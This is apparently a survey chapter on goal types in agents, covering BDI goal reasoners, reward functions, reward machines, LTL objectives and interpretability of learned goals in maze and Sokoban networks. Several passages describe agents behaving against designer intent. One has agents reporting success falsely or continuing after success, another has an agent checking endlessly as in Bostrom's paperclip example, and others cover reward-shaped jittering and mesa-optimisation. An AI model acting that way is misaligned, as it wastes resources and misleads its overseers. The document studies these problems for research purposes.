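Aha's group tested the program in battles of four aircraft against four. They used 100 random starting positions and played each one twice, swapping sides, for 200 battles. The program won 165 and lost 5 against RIPR, a program designed with help from former fighter pilots. Against a version of itself with every component simplified, it won 127 and lost 50. It changed its goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles. The whole design seems to have worked well, but the simplified version also had weaker prediction and planning, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from changing goals.

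In *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder classify the forms that expectations can take. An expectation about the state after an action is a poor substitute for a maintenance goal. Suppose a rover should keep its charge at 20% or more, but its plan predicts 18% at the end of a long drive. If the battery then reads 18%, there is no discrepancy, and an agent that reacts only to discrepancies will do nothing. If the plan predicts 75% and the reading is 60%, the agent will look for an explanation even though the charge is well above the limit. The search may reveal a faulty battery early, but to enforce the limit, the designer has to give the planner a constraint or add a separate test, such as the tactical battle manager's check for low fuel.

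When a rule for creating goals protects a condition, each goal can end while the rule remains. If ARTUE's ship meets two storms on one voyage, the first triggers a shelter goal, which ends when the danger has passed, and the second triggers a new one. A waiting maintenance goal also creates a series of recovery goals, but it stays in the goal base between them, whereas in calm weather ARTUE's list of pending goals contains nothing about storms.

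A rule that generates goals is harder to manage than a maintenance goal. An operator who cancels the shelter goal hasn't cancelled the rule that produced it, so the next storm may produce the same goal again. Such a rule also has no drop condition. If the underwater vehicle joined an exercise with friendly ships that use sonar, it would keep retreating from their pings until someone changed its rules. A maintenance goal to stay away from hostile vessels could end, or be suspended, when the exercise began.

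Some systems enforce safety conditions in the vehicle's controller instead of listing them as goals. The underwater vehicle's controller computes collision-free paths for whichever goal the agent is pursuing. In the disaster-response design behind GRIM, a program translates a temporal-logic specification into a finite automaton for each vehicle. The automaton includes safe responses to problems, such as landing an aircraft or returning it to base for fuel. The goal reasoner can change the vehicle's destination without removing these safeguards.

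### Patrolling without a goal to patrol

McKenney and Ruml argue that a separate goal reasoner is unnecessary. ARTUE did worse without one, but they consider this weak evidence because removing a component from a system that depends on it does not show that other designs need it. They propose instead giving the agent a single goal, to minimise cost, and a planner that can handle uncertainty.

The planner uses *hindsight optimisation*. It samples 30 possible worlds that fit the agent's observations, each with a different guess about what the agent can't see. For each available action, it then plans ahead in every sampled world as if the guess were correct. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

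In the test, a navy ship protected four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a 7 × 7 grid. The penalty was 1 for a move, 10 for damage to the navy ship and 40 for its loss, and 20 for damage to a cargo ship and 80 for its loss. Each method ran for 30 time steps in 200 random worlds, with three trials in each world.

Hindsight optimisation had a lower average cost than fixed patrols, patrols that reacted to attacks and a version of itself that never updated its beliefs. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship patrolled and destroyed submarines although it had no goal of doing either. In one example, it stayed still to avoid the cost of moving because it believed there were no submarines, but changed its behaviour when two cargo ships came under attack.

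McKenney and Ruml describe the patrolling as a strategic type of maintenance goal, but it has no entry in a goal base and no drop condition. The ship stops patrolling when moving no longer seems worth its cost, so a change in the costs or in the ship's beliefs could end the patrol without any record that a goal had ended.

The experiment shows that an agent can protect ships in a small simulated world without a separate goal reasoner. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, so their results don't establish that hindsight optimisation works as well. Two of their comparison methods resemble ARTUE's benchmarks, but their simulated world is much simpler than the Navy simulator.

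### Learning that a rescue is over

ARTUE's designers wrote its goal-selection rules by hand. Powell and colleagues built a version, T-ARTUE, that learns from an expert which goal to choose. It stores past cases, each with a situation, the right goal for it and that goal's intensity. When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE selects the goal from the most similar case, taking some account of intensity.

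In one scenario, the ship has to rescue a sinking vessel and then head for port. At first, T-ARTUE fails to recognise that the rescue is complete. Its observations include `rescued(ship2)`, but the cases for heading to port may omit this fact or give it too little weight.

This mistake is likely because one fact has little effect on the similarity score, which is the share of a case's total weight that matches the new situation. Each case contains 40 to 70 facts, which initially have equal weight. In a case with 50 facts, one fact changes the score by only two percentage points, so the situation just after the rescue can still look very much like a rescue.

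T-ARTUE is less likely to ask the expert for help when the match is closer, so it is unlikely to ask about a completed rescue that closely resembles an unfinished one. The expert can correct the mistake after the trial, and T-ARTUE then adjusts the weights.

Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on 30 trials in each of two scenarios and repeated the training ten times, with a program playing the expert. When the expert criticised every mistake, T-ARTUE reached 90% of the performance of ARTUE's hand-written rules after five trials in the submarine scenario and 15 in the iceberg scenario. With less frequent criticism, it learned more slowly but did nearly as well in the long run. With no criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because its own questions could not correct an early false assumption.

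The GOAL language prevents this mistake by removing a goal as soon as the agent believes the goal has been achieved. T-ARTUE had this belief too, but it had to learn to treat it as a reason to move on from the goal.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can face a similar difficulty if its task and progress are stored only as text, because the model has to infer from that text whether to continue. Even if the text includes a report that every software test has passed, the work ends only if the model stops in response or another program checks for the report and stops the agent.

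Agiollo and Omicini warn that developers increasingly ignore BDI concepts when they build agents from machine-learning models. They call the view that these concepts are unnecessary "eliminativism", a term they take from Ricci and colleagues. They accept that leaving the concepts out may do little harm in simple systems with few agents, but argue that it weakens the engineering of larger ones.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) proposes keeping the BDI structure around the language model. Users, alerts and policies supply the goals and constraints, and the intentions are active plans and queued tool calls. The model may draft a plan, but separate components decide whether to adopt it, and they monitor and revise it.

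In Nowaczyk's main example, an agent looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a goal manager creates a diagnosis task. A language model suggests a cause and a sequence of tests, and other components check each proposed tool call before it runs. If a simulation shows the risk is too high, a supervisor authorises a reversible reduction in power and alerts a human. The diagnosis task can then end, but the system that receives alerts remains and can create another task the next time a vehicle overheats.

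ReAct, a widely used pattern that Nowaczyk also discusses, has less structure. It prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, so each result can inform the next step. People can read the resulting record, but the loop can run indefinitely unless the designer sets limits.

Explicit goal records would make several errors in a long task easier to tell apart. The table below applies some of Nowaczyk's safeguards to them.

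| Error | Evidence in a log | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | the agent reports success while the success condition is false | check the condition before accepting the report |
| Continuing after success | the agent keeps making tool calls after the condition has become true | check the condition after each call |
| Losing a constraint | a call violates a limit set earlier | check every call against the limit |
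| Continuing without progress | the agent repeats calls while the condition stays false | set a budget for time or calls |

Testing only the final result would miss some of these differences. Suppose one coding agent never fixes a bug, while another fixes it, keeps editing and breaks the program again. Both fail the final test, but the second failed because it did not stop. To detect this, an evaluator has to record when the success condition first became true as well as when the agent finished. The evaluator could then compare agents that use the same language model, with and without a separate goal record, to help determine whether the record reduces such errors.

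A budget prevents endless work, but it doesn't determine whether the goal has succeeded. If the fleet agent uses up its budget during a diagnosis, the vehicle may still be overheating, so the goal manager should mark the task as unfinished and pass it to a person.

Constraints are easiest to enforce when a program can check them against individual tool calls. The program can enforce a limit on how far the fleet agent may reduce a vehicle's power throughout a long task, even if the model no longer takes the limit into account. An instruction not to worry customers is harder to enforce this way, because whether a message is worrying depends on its wording and on what the customer already knows.

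## What changes when the goal becomes a reward to maximise?

Most of the agents described so far store a goal that their program can look up, suspend or delete. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer instead writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number at each step. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the expected total reward. The total usually includes a *discount factor* γ slightly below 1, so a reward of 1 received after *t* steps counts as γᵗ. This method doesn't require a goal base, so there may be no entry to remove when the agent has done what the designer wanted.

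### Paying for each type of goal

For an achievement goal, a designer can reward the agent for reaching the state and then end the *episode*, the run over which the algorithm adds up reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard test grid in which the agent gets +1 for entering the goal cell and −1 for entering a fire, and either one ends the episode.

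Encoding an achievement goal as a reward includes specifying when the episode ends. If the designer rewarded a rover for every step it spent at a site and let the episode continue, the best policy would be to stay there. If the designer instead rewarded each arrival, the best policy would be to leave and return as often as possible. Both policies satisfy the achievement goal ◇(at site).

Discounting can favour a faster route to the goal over a more reliable one. With γ = 0.998 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a route that takes 100 steps and succeeds 95% of the time is worth about 0.78. A route that always succeeds but takes 250 steps is worth about 0.61, so a maximiser takes the riskier one. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) accept this trade-off in *DeepLTL* because they want efficient policies. They also describe *eventual discounting*, under which a late success is worth as much as an early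 one.

For a maintenance goal such as keeping a battery charged, the designer can reward the agent for each step in which the condition φ holds, or once at the end if φ never failed. Rewarding each step gives partial credit, like the linear utility function of Haddawy and Hanks. A short lapse reduces the total only slightly, and the agent still has a reason to restore φ afterwards. A single reward at the end matches □φ on a finite run, but the training algorithm gets no signal until the run is over, and after one lapse the agent can no longer gain any reward by recharging.

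Designers usually encode an avoidance goal as a penalty or a dead end. With a finite penalty, the agent will risk a breach if the expected gain is large enough. If a short cut past a crater saves energy worth 0.05 and carries a 2% risk of falling in, a maximiser takes it unless the penalty for falling exceeds 2.5. A dead end, which stops the episode at the breach, deters the agent only if it expects a positive total reward from continuing. Suppose a rover beside a crater gets a reward of 1 for reaching a site 200 steps away, but loses 0.01 on every step, even when it waits. Ignoring discounting, the trip brings a total of −1, so the rover does better to drive into the crater unless the penalty for doing so is about 1 or more.

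| Intended goal | Reward | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|---|
| ◇φ | 1 on reaching φ, then the episode ends | arrives early |
| ◇φ | 1 for each step in which φ holds | arrives early and stays |
| □φ | 1 for each step in which φ holds | keeps lapses rare and short |
| □φ | 1 at the end if φ never failed | avoids any lapse, but may give up after one |
| □¬ψ | a finite penalty for entering ψ | weighs the risk against the gain |
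| □¬ψ | the episode ends on entering ψ | avoids ψ if the rest of the episode is worth having |

The second and third rows contain the same reward function. Only the designer's intention makes it an achievement goal in one row and a maintenance goal in the other.

### Reward machines

A reward that depends only on the rover's location cannot express the goal "do an experiment, then return to base", because the base is the same location before and after the experiment. A *reward machine* keeps track of whether the experiment has been done. It is a finite automaton, like those that planners build from temporal formulas, except that each transition also gives a reward. It has a finite set of states *U*, an initial state *u*_I, a set of events Σ, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and event, and a function *r* that gives the reward.

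In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan (2024) give a machine for a rover that must avoid holes until it reaches its target. The formula for this goal is ¬(in hole) U (at target).

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ (under way) | neither in a hole nor at the target | *u*₀ | 0 |
| *u*₀ (under way) | at the target | *u*₁ (succeeded) | 1 |
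| *u*₀ (under way) | in a hole | *u*₂ (failed) | −∞ |

Both *u*₁ and *u*₂ are final, so a fall after the rover arrives doesn't undo the success. The infinite penalty makes the ban on holes a hard constraint. With a finite penalty and a way back from *u*₂ to *u*₀, the machine would encode only a preference for staying out of holes.

### Reward machines in a BDI agent

Reward machines originally helped reinforcement learning agents learn from fewer samples. Yao and colleagues use them to track a BDI agent's goals. For each goal, the agent stores the formula, its reward machine, the machine's current state, the event it is trying to bring about and the plan it has chosen to bring that event about.

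1. **Beliefs.** The agent reads its sensors and advances every machine that the new information affects, including those of suspended goals.
2. **Goals.** It drops each goal that has come true and each goal whose constraint it has violated, together with the plans and subgoals that served them.
3. **Action.** It chooses an intention and takes one step, which may be to select a plan, carry out an action or adopt a subgoal.

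In this design, a plan is anything that returns a next step on request. It can be a sequence written by a programmer or a learned policy that takes the current state and returns an action. When the machine reaches *u*₁ or *u*₂, the agent drops the goal and stops calling the policy, so the policy doesn't need to learn when to stop. The machine for "never let the battery run empty" has no success state, so during a run the agent can drop that goal only by violating it.

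Yao and colleagues tested the agent on a 21 × 21 grid with ten randomly placed holes. The rover started at a base in the centre with a 50-unit battery. It had one goal to recharge and between 8 and 15 other goals, each to do an experiment at a random cell and later return to base. The written plans and the learned policy both followed shortest paths regardless of the holes, so a tree search had to select and order plans to keep the rover out of the holes.

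With up to 11 experiments, the rover completed all of them in each of 50 runs. With 15, it completed 14.5 on average, and some of those layouts may have had no complete solution. Falling into a hole or running out of charge scored −∞, so the finite averages mean neither happened in any run. The evaluation had no comparison method, and the results don't separate written plans from learned ones, so it is unclear how much the reward machines or the learned policy contributed.

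### One more check

Suppose a rover will earn a reward *R* if it is at the right site when the run ends, and it is 99% certain that it is there now. It could take another position reading and correct any error it finds, which would raise its chance of success to 99.9%. The check is worth

(0.999 − 0.99) × *R* = 0.009*R*.

An agent that maximises expected reward makes the check whenever the penalty for checking is less than this. A BDI agent with the same evidence may stop without checking. If 99% is enough for its program to add "at site" to the belief base, that belief is a drop condition, and the agent removes the goal without comparing the value of a check with its penalty.

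Later checks are worth less. If each one removes 90% of the remaining risk, the second is worth 0.0009*R* and the third 0.00009*R*. With a penalty of 0.0001*R* per check, the maximiser makes two and then stops. With no penalty, another check always raises the expected reward.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep checking, and a very capable machine might devote enormous resources to this.

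One reply is that actions carry penalties, which end the checking in the rover example. But the reward function has to include the relevant penalties. If it penalises the rover's use of energy but not of its operator's time, the rover may keep asking Earth to confirm its position. Discounting also penalises checking if the reward arrives only afterwards. With γ = 0.998, a four-step check is just worth making, because 0.998⁴ × 0.999 is about 0.991, which is more than 0.99. A five-step check is not, since it lowers the value to about 0.989. Eventual discounting would remove this penalty.

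A more direct remedy is to end the episode as soon as the agent completes the task, as Jackermeier and Abate do during training. The agent gets its reward at that point, so it has nothing to gain from checking. This relies on a separate program to detect success correctly. After training, another program has to end the task in the same way, because the policy has had no feedback on what to do after a success.

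A designer could also set a threshold and give the full reward for any course of action with at least a 99% chance of success. Once the agent reaches that threshold, an extra check adds no reward. But if the check also carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer stopping, so the designer still needs a small penalty to break the tie. The agent may also have a reason to check whether its 99% estimate is right.

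The BDI agent's way of stopping also has a drawback, because the agent will be in the wrong place one time in a hundred. If the reward for a successful visit is 1,000 times the penalty for a check, the expected benefit of the check is nine times its penalty, and the maximiser is right to make it. The argument also applies only to agents that weigh up expected reward, and training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it will do so.

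### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A reward function is *Markov* if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks such rewards can express, where a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

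No Markov reward can express the task of crossing a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The reward would have to make "always north" and "always east" equally good, and better than any policy that changes direction. But if north and east are both optimal in every cell, a policy that goes north in some cells and east in others is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set contains exactly the policies that keep to those lists.

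Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records the rover's first move, the designer can reward the rover for repeating it. A reward machine adds memory in the same way, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and LTL can both produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. The same paper also gives an ordering that Markov rewards can produce and LTL cannot, so LTL is not strictly more expressive than Markov rewards.

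The basic goal types need very little memory, since a two-state automaton is enough for each. Choosing the size of the rewards is often harder.

Abel and colleagues show this with a version of the fire grid where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two extremely cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both policies steer in a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. The researchers' algorithm found a reward under which a learning agent quickly adopted one of them. With the usual +1 and −1, the penalty discouraged the agent from entering the fire, but the agent learned to be slightly less cautious than the designers had specified.

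### Goals without a learning guarantee

Even if a formula captures the task, an agent may be unable to learn it reliably. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied when an algorithm can guarantee, in every environment, that its policy will very probably be close to the best possible after a limited number of samples. They prove that this is possible for an LTL goal if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. Such a goal is both a safety property and a co-safety property. Plain achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals are each only one of the two, so no algorithm can give this guarantee for them.

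Their proof uses a pair of environments that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose a rover stands between two gates. One leads to the site, and the other leads into a crater that the rover can't leave. Both gates are stiff, so each attempt to open one succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens. The rover can start again as often as it likes during training, but it learns nothing about which gate is which until one of them opens. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

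*N* = log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

attempts. For a 90% chance of choosing correctly, this means at least 161 attempts if *p* is 1%, and at least 1,609 if *p* is 0.1%. The rover doesn't know *p*, so no number of attempts fixed in advance is always enough. The example works equally well for ◇(at site) and □¬(in crater). When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a problem of this form, the number of samples needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

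A deadline restores the guarantee. For example, whether an agent has met the goal "reach the site within 500 steps" or "stay out of the crater for 500 steps" is settled after 500 steps. Knowing a lower limit for *p* also helps. Discounted rewards allow a guarantee too, because rewards in the distant future hardly count, but switching to them changes the goal as well as the learning method. The theorem is about the worst case, so an agent may still learn ◇φ or □φ well in an ordinary environment.

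### Networks that follow temporal instructions

The results above concern policies trained for one task at a time, whereas Jackermeier and Abate trained a single network, DeepLTL, to follow LTL instructions it had not seen before. In each training episode, the network gets a random sequence of regions to reach, often with other regions to avoid on the way. Completing the sequence earns 1, entering a forbidden region earns −1, and either one ends the episode. When the network later gets a new formula, a program builds an automaton from it and lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula. The program then picks the sequence with the highest value, as estimated by the network. The automaton, rather than the network, tracks what the agent has already done.

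An older method, LTL2Action, rewrites the formula after each step, as planners do in formula progression. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method can't handle instructions such as □φ, because progression never turns such a formula into "true" and so the agent never receives a positive reward.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues compared DeepLTL with their own network, StructLTL, and with GenZ-LTL, which Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time*. In their test, a simulated robot drove among coloured zones, and all the green zones disappeared the first time it entered a purple one. The table shows averages over ten training runs of each method.

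| Task | Measure | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve: visit all four colours | success rate | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Avoid, then achieve: no purple or yellow until at red, then green | success rate | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Achieve repeatedly: keep revisiting red, green and yellow | rounds in 1,000 steps | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Achieve, then maintain: reach red and stay there | steps maintained out of 1,000 | 563 | 412 | 646 |

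GenZ-LTL considers one target at a time, so in the first task it often enters purple too early and can no longer visit green. In the last task, StructLTL held its position for far longer than the 30 or 60 steps required in training. It still fell well short of 1,000 steps, partly because it had to travel to the zone first.

Avoidance can also affect which target an agent should choose. Jackermeier and Abate gave the robot a choice between green and yellow, in a layout where it could hardly reach green without crossing a forbidden blue zone. DeepLTL succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 9% for a method that chose its target without considering the blue zone.

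Guo and colleagues argue that penalties are a poor way to enforce avoidance when it conflicts with progress, and they train GenZ-LTL with a hard constraint instead. The network learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead, and the training objective rewards progress only where the agent can avoid a violation altogether. They tested it on tasks that permanently ban a region, in runs ten times as long as those in training. Across three tasks in the coloured-zone world, GenZ-LTL broke the ban in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. This is a large improvement, but a policy trained with a hard constraint can still violate it.

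GenZ-LTL also has a rule for giving up. If the robot has not reached its current target within a time limit, a program outside the network switches to another target that would also advance the task. The limit depends on the longest time the robot took to reach any target late in training. If no targets are left, the program reports failure. Guo and colleagues point out that the task may still have been possible, because an earlier choice of target could have ruled out a solution. The program can abandon a goal too early, as a BDI agent can when it wrongly believes its goal is impossible.

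## Can these categories classify the goals that networks learn?

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL both rely on a program outside the network to store the task and detect when it has ended. Many trained networks run without such a program. If one heads for the same kind of object in many different mazes, an observer may attribute a *learned goal* to it, meaning a goal that nobody wrote into the network. It is harder to tell whether this is an achievement goal, a maintenance goal or something else.

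To classify a learned goal, an observer has to find out three things that the programmer of a BDI agent writes down: a satisfaction condition (what has to be true), a trigger (what makes the agent act on the goal) and a rule for when to stop pursuing it. Reinforcement learning has its own definition of a goal, which covers only the satisfaction condition. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a compact description and a function that measures progress towards it.

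### What each type predicts

Suppose a robot has learned to go to a target square in a maze that also contains a pit. The table shows what it should do under five possible learned goals.

| Learned goal | After success | After something undoes the result | When failure is foreseeable | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve: reach the target | stops or turns to something else | does not return, unless another goal requires it | looks for another route before arrival, but does not guard its position afterwards | no breach is possible |
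| Maintain reactively: be at the target | does nothing while it is there | goes back | waits until it has lost its position | goes back, since losing its position is the breach |
| Maintain proactively: be at the target | watches for threats | goes back | acts beforehand | goes back |
| Avoid: never enter the pit | never finally succeeds | has no result to undo | turns away from the pit | leaves, gives up or carries on, depending on a separate rule |
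| Maximise: spend as much time as possible at the target | keeps adding to its total | goes back if the gain exceeds the cost | acts beforehand if the gain exceeds the cost | carries on with a lower total |

A maximiser and a robot with a proactive maintenance goal can look alike, because both protect their position and return to it. They should differ when returning means giving up a lot, because the maximiser stops going back once the loss outweighs the gain, whereas a plain maintenance goal has no such limit.

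These predictions come from the rules for programmed agents, and experiments have yet to test whether they hold for learned goals. The main studies of maze-solving and puzzle-solving networks examine which target a network pursues or how it plans, but don't sort its goals into these types. Other researchers have borrowed parts of the vocabulary. Jackermeier and colleagues gave networks temporal formulas as instructions. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues inferred the beliefs, desires and destinations of simulated pedestrians from their movements.

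### Training that stops at the target

The situations that would distinguish the types of goal often don't occur in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin lies at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set.

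Those two goals have different targets, but goals with the same target can also differ in what they require after arrival. If every training episode ends on arrival, the set contains all of these same-target goals. Suppose a network reaches its target after *T* steps, with a discount factor of γ per step. The table compares three goals it might have learned. The third column assumes that the run continues for *n* more steps, where *n* is even, and that stepping off the target and back takes two steps.

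| Possible learned goal | Total if the episode ends on arrival | Highest total if it continues | After a push off the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target (1 for the first arrival) | γᵀ | γᵀ | has no reason to return |
| Reach it and stay (1 for each step there) | γᵀ | γᵀ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) | returns |
| Be there as often as possible (1 for each arrival) | γᵀ | γᵀ(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γⁿ) | returns |

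If episodes end on arrival, every policy scores the same under all three goals, so training data from such episodes cannot favour one goal over the others. The formulas ◇(at target), ◇□(at target) and □◇(at target) are also all true on a finite trace that ends with the first arrival.

Avoidance goals have the same problem when a breach ends the episode, as it did in DeepLTL's training. "Never enter the pit", "leave the pit at once" and "spend as little time as possible in the pit" then all fit the same behaviour, because the network has never had to act from inside the pit.

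Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to find an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different object. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put two objects in each new maze, ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

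They then gave each object a single score for each agent. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. This is good evidence that the agents had fairly consistent preferences between targets. But the record stops when the agent reaches the first object, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have stayed there, left or gone on to the second. Because of the step penalty, the goal "end the episode as soon as possible" also fits the training.

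The rule for ending episodes can change what a network learns. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that learned to reach given goals in navigation tasks. When training episodes did not end on arrival, the agents learned to jitter around the goal, which kept their penalties low or their reward for closeness high. This behaviour resembles staying or maximising more than reaching. When the reward was positive and rose as the agent got closer, the agents learned to avoid states that end an episode, even when such a state was the goal, because ending the episode would have stopped the reward. Since the jittering agents were trained on episodes that continued after arrival, their behaviour does not show what a network trained on episodes that ended there would do if an episode continued.

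### Disturbances after arrival

To separate the goals, a researcher could let the episode continue after the network arrives and then change its situation in several ways.

1. **Wait.** An agent that keeps stepping off the target and back on seems to be counting arrivals. An agent that stays put is harder to interpret, because it may be maintaining its position or may simply have nothing left to do.
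2. **Offer an alternative.** Brown and Young's test mazes already contain a second object. An agent that goes on to it is treating the first as finished, whereas an agent with a goal of staying at the first should ignore it.
3. **Push the agent off the target.** An agent that has finished has no reason to return.
4. **Give a warning.** Suppose a light flashes before every push, and the agent can lock its wheels. With proactive maintenance, it locks them when the light flashes. With reactive maintenance, it waits for the push and then drives back. The agent needs some earlier experience of the light for this test to be fair.
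5. **Make returning expensive.** The price at which an agent stops returning shows how it weighs its position against other things.

All these situations are new to a network whose training episodes ended on arrival. Its response shows how its training happens to generalise, which might differ in another training run. A single robot that wanders off after arrival therefore proves little, so researchers would need to test several networks in many mazes. Brown and Young's study covered over 100 training sequences, so experiments on this scale are practical for small networks.

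The result also depends on whether the network has memory. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where reaching the cheese ended the episode. They write its activations as a function of the maze's layout and the positions of the cheese and the agent. Suppose the episode continued after the agent reached the cheese, with the cheese still in place, and someone moved the agent back to a square it had already crossed. The network would receive the same image as before and give each action the same probability. If it had been heading for the cheese from that square, it would head there again.

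A network of this kind would therefore behave as if it were maintaining its position, even though its designers trained it only to reach the cheese. If the cheese disappeared when the agent reached it, the image would change and the network might do something else. To pursue a target once and then stop, a network needs either a memory of its success or a visible sign of it. If it relies on a visible sign, whether it stops depends partly on the environment, so a test should specify what the network can see after it succeeds.

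*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) proves a general version of this point for agents that follow a reward machine. If two histories end in the same environment state but the agent's action probabilities there differ, the histories must have left the machine in different states. A push provides two histories to compare, one from before the first arrival and one from after it. If the agent's action probabilities on a given square are the same both times, its behaviour there gives no sign that it has recorded its success.

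### What a finite test leaves open

No finite run can confirm a maintenance goal, and an agent that has stayed away from its old target for 1,000 steps may still go back. A researcher can instead estimate how often the agent fails. If it returns after all 50 independent pushes made under the same conditions, its failure rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of pushes.

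A limit on memory makes stronger conclusions possible. Shehab and colleagues show that histories of up to

*l* = |*S*| × *u*²

steps are enough to infer a reward machine that explains the agent's policy, where |*S*| is the number of states in the environment and *u* is an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. For a maze with 64 squares and a machine with at most three states, *l* is 576. The limit rules out, for instance, a machine that counts 1,000 visits before it changes the agent's behaviour.

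This test is demanding even for a small maze because the observer has to know the agent's action probabilities after every possible history up to that length, although Shehab and colleagues reduce the work by choosing which histories to extend. The result also assumes that the agent maximizes the reward from some reward machine plus a small bonus for randomness. A trained network may not do this, and the observer isn't given a limit on the number of states in the machine that the network resembles.

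*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar conditions for identifying goals from behaviour. In principle, an observer who can see everything and design new environments can identify an agent's goal by experiment, provided the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. Both assumptions about the agent are doubtful for any learned system. The study therefore looks inside the model for representations of its surroundings and its plans.

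### Targets and plans inside trained networks

Among the 128 channels at one point in their maze network, Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activations track the position of the cheese. They tested whether the network uses these channels by replacing their activations with values from other mazes. At forks where one path leads to the cheese and another to the top-right corner, the replacement changed the most likely action in 40% of cases if the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

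The network therefore represents a target and uses it to choose its actions. The experiments do not show a rule for ending the pursuit, and training did not require one, because each episode ended when the agent reached the cheese.

Later work studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that a network represents its planned box movements in a form that influences its actions, but found no mechanism for comparing alternative plans. These results are evidence of a plan, but not of a rule for when the goal ends.

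Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same family. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations, the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Together these directions form a plan, which the network revises as it works. In one example, the plan changed to push a box to a different target.

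Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affects behaviour by building levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They altered the activations to represent "never" along the short route and a step towards the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the routes were for the agent and 80.6% when they were for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

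In these plans, "never" means "not again before the episode ends." Bush and colleagues therefore show plans that lead boxes to targets, but not what the network would do once every box was in place. Continuing the episode past that point could reveal this. The network would have something like an ending rule if the classifiers then predicted "never" for every square and the agent stopped pushing, but not if the plan filled up again with new pushes.

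Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how such a network builds its plan. What they call path channels store the planned moves directly. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network extends each path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. When a path reaches a target, negative signals stop it from growing further.

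Those signals are a rule for when to stop drawing the path, not for when to stop pursuing the goal. A finished route to a site doesn't determine what a rover does when it arrives. The study does show that the network represents a target and has a plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning structures in four other networks that they trained separately.

They go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. As evidence that the learned goal differs from the reward, they point out that each move reduces the reward by 0.1 in training, but the values in the path channels do not fall with path length. This difference concerns what the network values along the way, and does not establish whether its goal is to solve the puzzle or to keep the boxes in place.

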